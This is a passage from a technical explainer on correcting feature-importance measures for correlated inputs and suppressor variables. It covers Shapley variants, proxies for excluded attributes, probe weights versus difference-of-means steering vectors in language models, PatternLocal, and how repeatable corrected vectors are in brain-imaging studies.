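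G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. The breakfast is independent of the disease, but it is a suppressor. With the numbers they chose, a glucose reading of 120 means about a 75% chance of diabetes if C was 20, but only about 0.5% if C was 60. Conditional Shapley values for predicting Y therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

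This association appears only once we know the glucose level, which both the breakfast and the disease affect. Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the input of interest but intervene on the others. The importance of input j alongside a set S of other inputs becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and they average this over sets S as in an ordinary Shapley value. Setting a patient's glucose by outside means would break its link with both breakfast and disease, so C gets zero. Its usefulness counts towards the credit for glucose instead.

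They object to causal Shapley values because these explain the model's output. The best linear score in this example is proportional to G − 0.4C. Intervening on breakfast alone leaves the average score unchanged, because the rise in glucose cancels the negative weight. But if we have already fixed glucose, a larger breakfast lowers the score. The average over the two orders is negative, so a larger breakfast still appears to protect against diabetes. This is correct as a description of the score and misleading only as a statement about diabetes.

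For a least-squares score, Q also gives C zero because C has no covariance with Y, and this requires no causal knowledge. Martin and Haufe consider such one-at-a-time measures insufficient, since some inputs are informative only in combination. Their example is the product of two independent coins coded as 0 and 1, but each of these coins is informative alone, because learning that one is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. If the coins are coded as −1 and +1 instead, neither alone helps predict the product, but together they determine it.

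In simulations with 3,000 random linear causal models, they compared the coefficient of one input before and after accounting for a second input. When the second input was mainly a common effect, like glucose, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, but intervening on it did not. However, the method needs a causal graph and two fitted models for every combination of an input and a set of other inputs. It also uses no trained score, so its result doesn't depend on whether a score reads an input.

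### Proxies for an excluded attribute

The question matters most when someone has deliberately left an input out. For example, a lender may exclude ethnic group from a score that still includes the applicant's district. Suppose the score adds 20 points for living in district A and has no other inputs. Two ethnic groups are equally common among applicants, and 80% of one group live in district A, compared with 30% of the other.

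Ethnic group has a weight of zero and a marginal Shapley value of zero for every applicant. Both values are correct in that the lender's formula does not use it. But the groups' average scores are 16 and 6, a gap of 10 points. For a two-valued input, Q equals this gap times √(p_a p_b), here 10 × 0.5 = 5, so Q is non-zero exactly when the two groups have different average scores.

Chen and colleagues suggest conditional Shapley values for detecting this kind of hidden dependence, but note that simpler methods, such as looking at correlations, can also detect it. The simpler methods seem better here. The conditional value of ethnic group is 2.5 for every member of the first group and −2.5 for every member of the second, a gap of 5 points, which is only half the real gap. The other half goes to the district, and the division would change again if we listed other features correlated with group.

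A non-zero Q doesn't show whether the score is unfair. Q would be the same whether or not the district had a sound connection with repayment, and whether group membership affects where people live or a common cause links the two. A score with a Q of zero could still be unfair. If the lender also gave points for something more common in the second group, the groups' average scores could be equal even though many people in the second group still lost 20 points because of their district.

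## How does the correction carry over to neural networks?

A layer of a neural network can have thousands of activations, many of them correlated, so the weights of a probe can mislead in the same way as those of a brain-imaging classifier. The probe is linear, so the covariance correction applies to it unchanged. The network's output is a nonlinear function of its inputs, so the correction applies to it only in part.

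### Probes and the difference between class means

Suppose we use LDA to train a probe for a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Let m be the mean activations of cases with the concept minus the mean activations of cases without it, and let Σ_within be the within-class covariance matrix. The probe's weights are

w = Σ_within⁻¹ m.

The covariance matrix over all the data also includes the spread between the classes. If a fraction p of cases have the concept, their mean lies (1 − p)m from the overall mean, and the mean of the other cases lies pm from it in the opposite direction. Therefore

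Σ = Σ_within + p(1 − p)m mᵀ,

where m mᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of m. Since Σ_within w = m, multiplying by w gives

Σw = m + p(1 − p)(m·w)m = [1 + p(1 − p)(m·w)]m.

The bracket is a positive number, so Σw is proportional to m. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the same formula for probes in language models. The weight vector is the direction that best detects the concept, and its activation pattern is the direction along which the activations differ.

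Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Let m = (2, 1), and let the within-class covariance matrix be

[ 2  1 ]
[ 1  1 ].

The weights are w = (1, 0), because multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (2, 1). The probe gives neuron 2 zero weight, although its average activation is higher when the concept is present. Within each class, neuron 2 rises by half a unit for each unit of neuron 1, so the difference of 2 between the class averages for neuron 1 predicts the difference of 1 for neuron 2. If both classes are equally common, the bracket is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and Σw is (3, 1.5), which points in the same direction as m.

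Q would suit a ranking of neurons, but a vector that we add to the activations must have the same units as they do, so m or Σw is the right form.

The identity is exact only for LDA and least squares, but it can be very close for other probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the vectors for 150 trained probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. It measures similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the activation pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models. Between the weights and the pattern, it was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

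The weights were also less stable than the pattern or the difference of means. The researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarities for these pairs were 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights, and 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference of means.

### Concept activation vectors

In image networks, researchers represent a concept by a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer that should point from images without the concept to images with it. The CAV is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) instead propose using each activation's covariance with the concept label, divided by the label's variance. For a label that is either 0 or 1, this equals the difference between the mean activations with and without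 the concept, so their pattern-based CAV doesn't require a classifier.

The researchers tested the two kinds of CAV on images in which they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. They then compared each image with a copy that differed only in the concept, and took the change in activations as the true concept direction.

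The pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, for all three datasets. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. We would expect this from the two-neuron example. However, the test somewhat favours the difference of means, because the average change between copies is itself one.

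Researchers often use CAVs to measure how sensitive a network's output is to a concept. The usual measure is the dot product of the CAV and the output's gradient (its slope in each activation). Suppose the output in the two-neuron example has gradient (1, −2). The sensitivity along m is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so moving along m leaves the output unchanged. A CAV made from the probe's weights, (1, 0), would give a sensitivity of 1.

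Pahde and colleagues checked this on the bird images, where the network had to use the defining body part because every other part was random. The standard test score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, so 0.5 means no consistent influence and 0 or 1 means the strongest possible influence. Pattern-based CAVs scored 0 or 1 in all three networks tested, while weight-based CAVs did so in only one.

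They also used CAVs to stop networks relying on artefacts, by penalising sensitivity to the artefact's CAV during further training. In VGG16, 62% of the explanation fell on the timestamp before correction. This dropped to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 54% with the best weight-based CAV.

The correction could reduce accuracy on some images. For ResNet18, another image network, the pattern-based CAV raised accuracy on images with added timestamps from 54% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. Pahde and colleagues recommend weight-based CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present.

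### Detecting and steering in language models

Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive. Researchers choose different vectors for this. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with the rescaled weights of emotion probes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a trained probe to predict whether a model will call a tool, but steers with the difference of means.

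Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two vectors in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma models) and 144 training examples per concept. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each method and concept on half of the test instructions, and evaluated it on the other half. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

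| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the probe did equally well at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. The tie in detection may partly reflect an easy task, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The vector in the third row, which Wu and colleagues trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce suitable text, steered much better than the difference of means. So even if the difference of means is the better of the two standard choices, it isn't the best possible steering vector.

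Sadeghi and Becker looked at directions in between as well. They used

(Σ_within + λI)⁻¹ m,

rescaled to length 1. With λ = 0 this is the LDA direction, and as λ grows it approaches m. In the two-neuron example, the direction is (1, 0) for λ = 0, (3, 1) for λ = 1 and close to (2, 1) for very large λ.

The experiments covered three language models and two concepts, truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews. A stronger push usually changes more than the intended behaviour, so all directions were compared at the same level of side effects, measured by how much the model's next-word predictions changed on unrelated text. In both tasks and all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to m than the best direction for detection was. When the comparison was repeated at ten layers in each model, the same ordering held, allowing for ties, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and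 concept.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than m. This advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts, and it varied with the layer. We can therefore be more confident that steering favors directions near m than that any particular direction is best. These results are for directions computed from the formula above, not for probes trained in the usual way.

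Steering vectors and probe weights also behave differently when we move them to another model, just as pattern entries and weights scale in opposite directions when units change. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of different models. They moved steering vectors with the map from the source model to the target model, and probe weights with the transpose of the map from target to source. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, but most of these cases were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria.

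### Where the linear argument stops

The activation pattern describes how activations differ when a concept is present. Steering changes the activations, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with them. For a small push, the effect is approximately the dot product of the output's gradient and the added vector. With the gradient (1, −2) from the example above, adding m has no effect, while adding the probe's weights does. With a gradient of (0, 1), the opposite is true. We can't derive the best steering vector from the covariance matrix because it contains no information about this gradient.

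Steering along m often works better, plausibly because it produces activations closer to those the later layers usually receive. This is a conjecture and does not follow from the theorem. Adding either (2, 0) or (2, 1) raises the probe's score by 2, but (2, 0) changes neuron 1 alone, although the two neurons normally rise together. The squared length relative to the within-class covariance is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (2, 1). Among all steps that raise the score by a given amount, a step along Σ_within w, which equals m, is always the shortest by this measure.

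The difference of means also includes whatever else differs between the two sets of examples. If the positive reviews in a dataset are longer than the negative ones, m partly points towards longer text, and adding it may change length as well as sentiment.

The effect of a single vector also varies from case to case. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that they repeated consistently.

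### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues tried to extend activation patterns from linear scores to whole networks. Each neuron computes a linear score of the previous layer's outputs before applying its nonlinear function, so it has its own weights and pattern. An ordinary gradient calculation works backwards from the output, multiplying by the weights at each layer. Their PatternNet method multiplies by the patterns instead, and their PatternAttribution method multiplies by the product of each weight and its pattern entry.

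Both methods give a suppressor zero importance when there is only one layer, but this can fail with two, even if both layers are linear. In the heartbeat example, x₁ records signal plus heartbeat and x₂ records only the heartbeat, with both independent and each of variance 1. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

n₁ = x₁ + x₂ and n₂ = x₂,

and the output n₁ − 2n₂. The output is x₁ − x₂, so its correct pattern is (1, 0).

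The output has covariance 1 with n₁ and 0 with n₂, so both methods pass everything back to n₁. The pattern of n₁ is (0.6, 0.4), because n₁ has variance 5 and covariances 3 and 2 with the inputs. Its weights are both 1, so both methods end with (0.6, 0.4), and the suppressor gets 40% of the total. The function is the same as before, only written in two steps.

The error comes from calculating each hidden neuron's pattern separately when the neurons are correlated. Haufe and colleagues' formula for several scores, which includes the inverse covariance matrix of the scores, would give the correct result here, but it would not be exact for a network with nonlinear neurons.

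Later work raised other objections. Wilming and colleagues cite studies which found that deep Taylor decomposition, the framework behind PatternAttribution, can produce almost any explanation depending on the choice of reference points. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports that both methods had weaknesses on a benchmark of nonlinear problems with suppressors.

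### Why a nonlinear score has no single correction

A linear score has one weight vector, while the gradient of a nonlinear score changes from case to case. For normally distributed inputs, a standard result called Stein's lemma gives the closest equivalent of Σw:

Cov(x, f(x)) = Σ × the average gradient of f.

This works well if the gradients mostly agree, but they may cancel out. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* has an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d, all independent and normally distributed. The inputs are

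x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

and the class depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The best score is their product,

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). The suppressor x₃ usually has a non-zero slope, so gradient-based explanations give it importance. But each slope averages zero over the dataset, so all three inputs have zero covariance with the score. A single correction for the whole dataset therefore gives zero importance to the two relevant inputs as well as the suppressor.

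### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, which the same paper introduces, applies the correction separately around each case. It has four steps:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for instance by grouping an image's pixels into small regions.
2. Fit a linear score to the model's output near the case, using a method such as LIME. This gives local weights w.
3. Apply these weights to real training data, giving more influence to data near the case.
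4. Calculate the covariance of each input with the resulting score, then divide it by the variance of the score plus a penalty.

The result is an activation pattern for the local linear score. The method uses this score instead of the true labels so that it explains the model rather than the task.

Take a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, and let all three variances be 1. The gradient is (1, 2, 1), and the covariance matrix of the inputs is

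[ 2  −1  1 ]
[ −1  2  −1 ]
[ 1  −1  1 ].

Multiplying them gives (1, 2, 0), so the suppressor's importance disappears and the other two inputs keep theirs.

The paper presents this result as true for any weighting that depends only on distance from the case. But its derivation uses the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, which is correct only if the weighting is very broad. If the data are weighted by a bell curve centred on the case, with a standard deviation of 10, the suppressor's importance is about 0.5% of x₂'s. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 18%, and with 0.1 it is 49%, almost the same as in the uncorrected gradient. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently, so the method has little correlation to use. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to show how the noise is correlated, but narrow enough that the model is roughly linear within it.

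### Nonlinear benchmarks

The main test used XAI-TRIS, a set of 40,000 artificial 64-by-64-pixel images with block shapes hidden in noise. In one nonlinear task, the class depended on whether two shapes had the same sign, and in another, the shapes appeared at random positions and angles. The researchers used classifiers that were at least 90% accurate and compared each explanation with the true location of the shapes.

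PatternLocal was clearly better than the other explanation methods on both tasks. However, when the shapes moved and the noise was correlated, two simple edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors don't use the classifier, so a good score on that task doesn't show that a method explains the classifier.

A second benchmark had 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and how much of the importance lay outside the lesions. Lower is better for both measures.

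| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Outside lesions, all regions | Outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

When all regions counted, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. It had the smallest distance only when the researchers limited the comparison to regions with an importance above 0.9. Even then, integrated gradients put more of its importance inside the lesions on average, though its results varied greatly between scans. The researchers consider the restricted comparison more realistic, but the ranking depends on the threshold.

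The researchers also tuned the methods by comparing their explanations with the true locations on separate validation images. For PatternLocal, this included tuning the width of the neighbourhood, whereas some of the other methods had nothing to tune. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true locations, so it would be harder to choose a good width. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each case. Each input must mean roughly the same thing across cases, which is much truer of aligned brain scans than of ordinary photographs.

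### What the conditional expected score still offers

Unlike PatternLocal, FIRM can be applied to a neural network without choosing a neighbourhood, and it detects curved relations that covariance misses. But if we examine inputs one at a time, it can't detect a relation that appears only when inputs are considered together. In the example with two signals, the average score is zero whatever the value of x₁, x₂ or x₃, so the FIRM of each input is zero.

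We can still measure a feature that combines inputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ have the same sign in a third of cases. The average score is then 0.55, compared with −0.28 in the other cases, so the importance of having the same sign is

(0.55 + 0.28) × √(1/3 × 2/3) = 0.39.

If we first remove the disturbance and test whether x₁ − x₃ and x₂ + x₃ have the same sign, the importance rises to 0.64. Both values are fairly large compared with the score's standard deviation of 1. Finding the right feature to test is difficult, however. Three inputs form only three pairs, but the pixels of a 64 by 64 image form more than eight million, and the relevant feature may involve many pixels at once.

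## How far can the corrected vector be trusted when the covariance is estimated?

Most of the examples so far used an exactly known covariance matrix. In practice we estimate the matrix from a sample, so the corrected vector reflects chance correlations in that sample and varies from one sample to another.

The computation has three steps:

1. Apply the trained score to a sample of cases.
2. Compute each input's covariance with the resulting scores.
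3. Divide each covariance by the standard deviation of its input in the same sample.

This involves no matrix inversion, and we never have to form Σ.

Published methods differ mainly in the last step. PennLINC, a neuroimaging group at the University of Pennsylvania, normalises by the actual target instead of by each input's spread, so its values still depend on the inputs' units. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* uses each brain measure's correlation with the score, which gives the same ranking as Q.

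### Sampling error

Suppose that the weights are fixed and the inputs are jointly normal. If an input has correlation r with the score, the standard error of its entry in Q, estimated from n cases, is approximately

sd(s) × √((1 − r²/2)/n).

For a score with a variance of 1 and an input unrelated to it, the standard error is 0.071 with 200 cases and 0.020 with 2,630. If r is 0.5, it falls slightly to 0.066 and 0.018. If the data are far from normal, we can instead resample the cases repeatedly with replacement and see how much Q varies.

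More inputs produce more false alarms on average, even though the number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. With 200 cases and 70,500 inputs unrelated to the score, about 3,500 inputs would have an importance above 0.14 in absolute value by chance.

Uncertainty in the weights adds to this error. If the weights come from a least-squares regression fitted to n cases, with errors of standard deviation σ, they contribute a standard error of about σ/√n to each entry of Q, however strongly the inputs are correlated. In the earlier example with 100 cases, σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.99, each weight had a standard error of about 0.7. The contribution to each entry of Q is only 0.1, because when one weight is too high the other is usually too low, and multiplying by Σ mostly cancels the two errors. If we estimate the covariances from another 100 cases, and the score has a variance of 1, an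 entry near zero has a total standard error of about √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14.

### When shrinking the covariance helps

For data with many inputs, Zien and colleagues recommend Schäfer and Strimmer's (2005) shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix. In its usual form, the method multiplies every sample correlation by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. It sets λ to roughly the total sampling variance of the correlations divided by the sum of their squares. λ is therefore near 1 when the correlations are mostly noise and near 0 when the sample is large and the correlations are strong.

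If R̂ is the sample correlation matrix, the corrected vector becomes

[(1 − λ)R̂ + λI]β = (1 − λ)R̂β + λβ,

so shrinkage moves Q towards the standardised weights. This helps if the inputs are really uncorrelated. For example, 1,000 uncorrelated inputs with standardised weights of 0.032 each have a true importance of 0.032, but with 100 cases the standard error is 0.1. Without shrinkage the estimated vector is mostly noise, while a λ near 1 gives almost the right answer.

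Shrinkage does harm when the correction depends on a real correlation. In Haufe and colleagues' two-class example, λ = 0.2 would change Q from (1.48, 0) to (1.54, 0.15), giving the suppressor some importance again. Shrinkage is optional for Q, but methods that invert the covariance matrix need something like it when there are more inputs than cases, because the sample matrix then has no inverse.

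### Training data and held-out data

Suppose the target equals x₁ and x₂ is independent of it. Least squares finds the correct weights, (1, 0). But in a training sample of 25 cases, the two inputs could easily have a correlation of 0.3 by chance. If both have a standard deviation of 1, Q is (1, 0.3) on the training data and close to (1, 0) on a large held-out sample, although the score is the same.

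The two vectors can also differ because the weights fit noise in the training data. With more inputs than cases, least squares can usually reproduce every training target exactly. Q on those data is then each input's covariance with the target, divided by the input's standard deviation. On new cases the score no longer equals the target, and Q describes how the inputs vary with the score's predictions.

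Held-out data are therefore better for explaining how a score behaves on new cases. They don't need labels, so the sample can often be large. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* instead computes the covariances on training data and averages the results over 40 splits. Averaging reduces the effect of any one split, but it can't remove chance correlations in the dataset as a whole.

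### The same score in another population

The corrected vector Q depends on the population, however much data is used to estimate it. The same score can have a different Q in different populations, as in the two harbours. With standardised weights of (1, 0), Q is (1, 0.8) where the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and (1, 0) where they are uncorrelated.

Pooling populations can give a vector that describes none of them. Suppose two equally large hospitals use this score, and the inputs are uncorrelated within each hospital. If both inputs average two standard deviations higher in the second hospital, their correlation in the pooled data is 0.5. The second input then gets half the importance of the first, although it has no importance within either hospital.

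The proportion of each class also matters. With the heavy ridge penalty in the two-class example, Q was (1.79, −0.74) when the classes were equally common. If only 1% of cases belong to the upper class, Q for the same score is (1.02, −0.74), and the suppressor's importance relative to the first input's rises from 41% to 72%. Medical studies often recruit similar numbers of patients and healthy people, so Q from such a study may not apply to the general population.

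### Repeatability in brain imaging

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, measured how well importance vectors repeat in new people. They used fMRI scans of 958 healthy young adults, with 70,500 connections as inputs. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves, and trained a separate score on each half. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here equals the ordinary correlation between the two vectors. Their version of the correction standardises each connection first, so it is Q.

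Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, ran a similar test on 5,260 children. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from 87,571 connections, and measured each connection's importance by its covariance with the predicted scores, without dividing by the standard deviations. The table gives average results for ridge regression in both studies. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values in the other half.

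| Study | Target | People per half | Accuracy | ICC of weights | ICC of corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zalesky | Fluid intelligence | 200 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Tian and Zalesky | Crystallised intelligence | 200 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Tian and Zalesky | Sex | 200 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Chen, Ooi and colleagues | Cognition | about 2,630 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Chen, Ooi and colleagues | Personality | about 2,630 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
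| Chen, Ooi and colleagues | Mental health | about 2,630 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The corrected vector was more repeatable than the raw weights for every target. With kernel ridge regression, which was also linear in this study, the ICC for cognition reached 0.75. Corrected vectors from 200 children were more repeatable than raw weights from 2,630.

The studies disagree about how repeatable one-at-a-time analysis is relative to other measures. Tian and Zalesky found that statistics computed separately for each connection were the most repeatable measure they tested, though their ICC stayed below 0.4 for cognition. In the larger study, the ICC of these statistics for cognition was 0.58, lower than for the corrected vectors. Chen, Ooi and colleagues suggest that penalties make predicted behaviour less noisy than measured behaviour. This is consistent with the smoothing effect of ridge regression,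 which can make a vector more repeatable without making it more accurate.

Multiplying by Σ can also make unrelated weight vectors look similar. Take 100 standardised inputs in two groups of 50, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and zero between groups. Two random weight vectors are nearly uncorrelated, but their corrected versions typically have a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value, because each group's total weight dominates the corrected values in that group. The correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative. This may be why the correction raised both the average ICC in Tian and Zalesky's study and its standard deviation, which went from 0.04 to 0.25 for fluid intelligence. A consistently high positive ICC does require the scores to have something real in common, but a few broad patterns may be enough.

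Tian and Zalesky also show how easily a study can overstate repeatability. When they compared ridge weights from the ten training sets of a ten-fold cross-validation, the ICC exceeded 0.98. Any two of those training sets share eight-ninths of their people, so high agreement between their weights is weak evidence that a new sample of people would give similar weights.

### Whitening before training

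In *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) change the inputs before training instead of correcting the weights afterwards. They trained logistic regressions with a ridge penalty to distinguish healthy people from people with bipolar disorder (861 participants in all) or schizophrenia (604). The inputs were the volumes of grey matter and cerebrospinal fluid in 140 brain regions.

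They whitened these inputs in pairs, partially for matching regions on the left and right and fully for grey matter and fluid in the same region. Full whitening multiplies a standardised pair by R^−½, where R is the pair's correlation matrix. After training, they multiplied the new weights v by the same matrix to get weights for the original inputs. The result, R^−½v, is still a weight vector, and we would need to multiply it by R to get Q, which is R^½v.

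Without a penalty, whitening doesn't change the final weights, because training finds the same score either way. With a penalty, whitening changes how much each score is penalised. For the near-duplicate inputs, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 gave weights of (0.36, 0.27). If we whiten the inputs first, the weights become (0.60, −0.07), which are the least-squares weights divided by 1.5. Q for this score is (0.53, 0.50). Whitening stops ridge from spreading weight across the pair, but it doesn't remove a suppressor's weight.

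If all the inputs were whitened together, the formula of Petiton and colleagues would again return ordinary weights. It therefore doesn't support their suggestion that the results would be closely related to the forward models of Haufe and colleagues.

Whitening barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.764 to 0.762 for bipolar disorder and from 0.817 to 0.810 for schizophrenia. But only three of the seven inputs with the largest weights were the same as before for bipolar disorder, and only two of the seven for schizophrenia. The researchers report that the new weights agreed better with published meta-analyses of brain differences in these disorders, though the overall correlation for schizophrenia remained statistically insignificant. The weights varied little across ten cross-validation folds, but these folds overlap, as Tian and Zalesky's did.

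### Repeatable but misleading vectors

Chen, Ooi and colleagues prove that repeatability is necessary for an accurate importance vector but not sufficient. Let f be the vector from one sample, f̄ its average over all possible samples, and f* the correct vector. Then

E‖f − f*‖² = ‖f̄ − f*‖² + E‖f − f̄‖².

Repeatability concerns only the last term, the variation between samples. A huge penalty would make every weight almost zero in every sample, so the weights would be repeatable but wrong. Similarly, the heavy ridge penalty in the two-class example gives the suppressor an importance of −0.74 in every large sample, although the suppressor is unrelated to the class.

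Prediction accuracy is a partial check on the corrected vector, Σw. A weight error along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue v adds to the squared prediction error in proportion to v, and to the squared error of Σw in proportion to v². For the near-duplicates, v is 1.95 for the sum of the inputs and 0.05 for their difference, so the weight errors that most affect Σw also most affect predictions. Chen, Ooi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between accuracy and the repeatability of the corrected vector across the 36 measures, but no clear relation across methods. For cognition, kernel ridge was less accurate than linear ridge (0.16 against 0.25), but its corrected vector was more repeatable (0.75 against 0.68).

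Even a perfectly accurate score with a perfectly repeatable vector may not answer a researcher's question. In an example from the same study, as with the heartbeat electrodes, one connection records ability minus head movement and another records only head movement. Suppose that ability and movement each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.3, because people with higher ability move less in the scanner. Q is then (0.81, −0.30) in every large sample. The second connection varies with ability only because head movement does, so we learn nothing from it about how the brain supports ability. Tian and Zalesky reduced this risk by removing the linear effects of age, sex and head movement from the cognitive scores before training.
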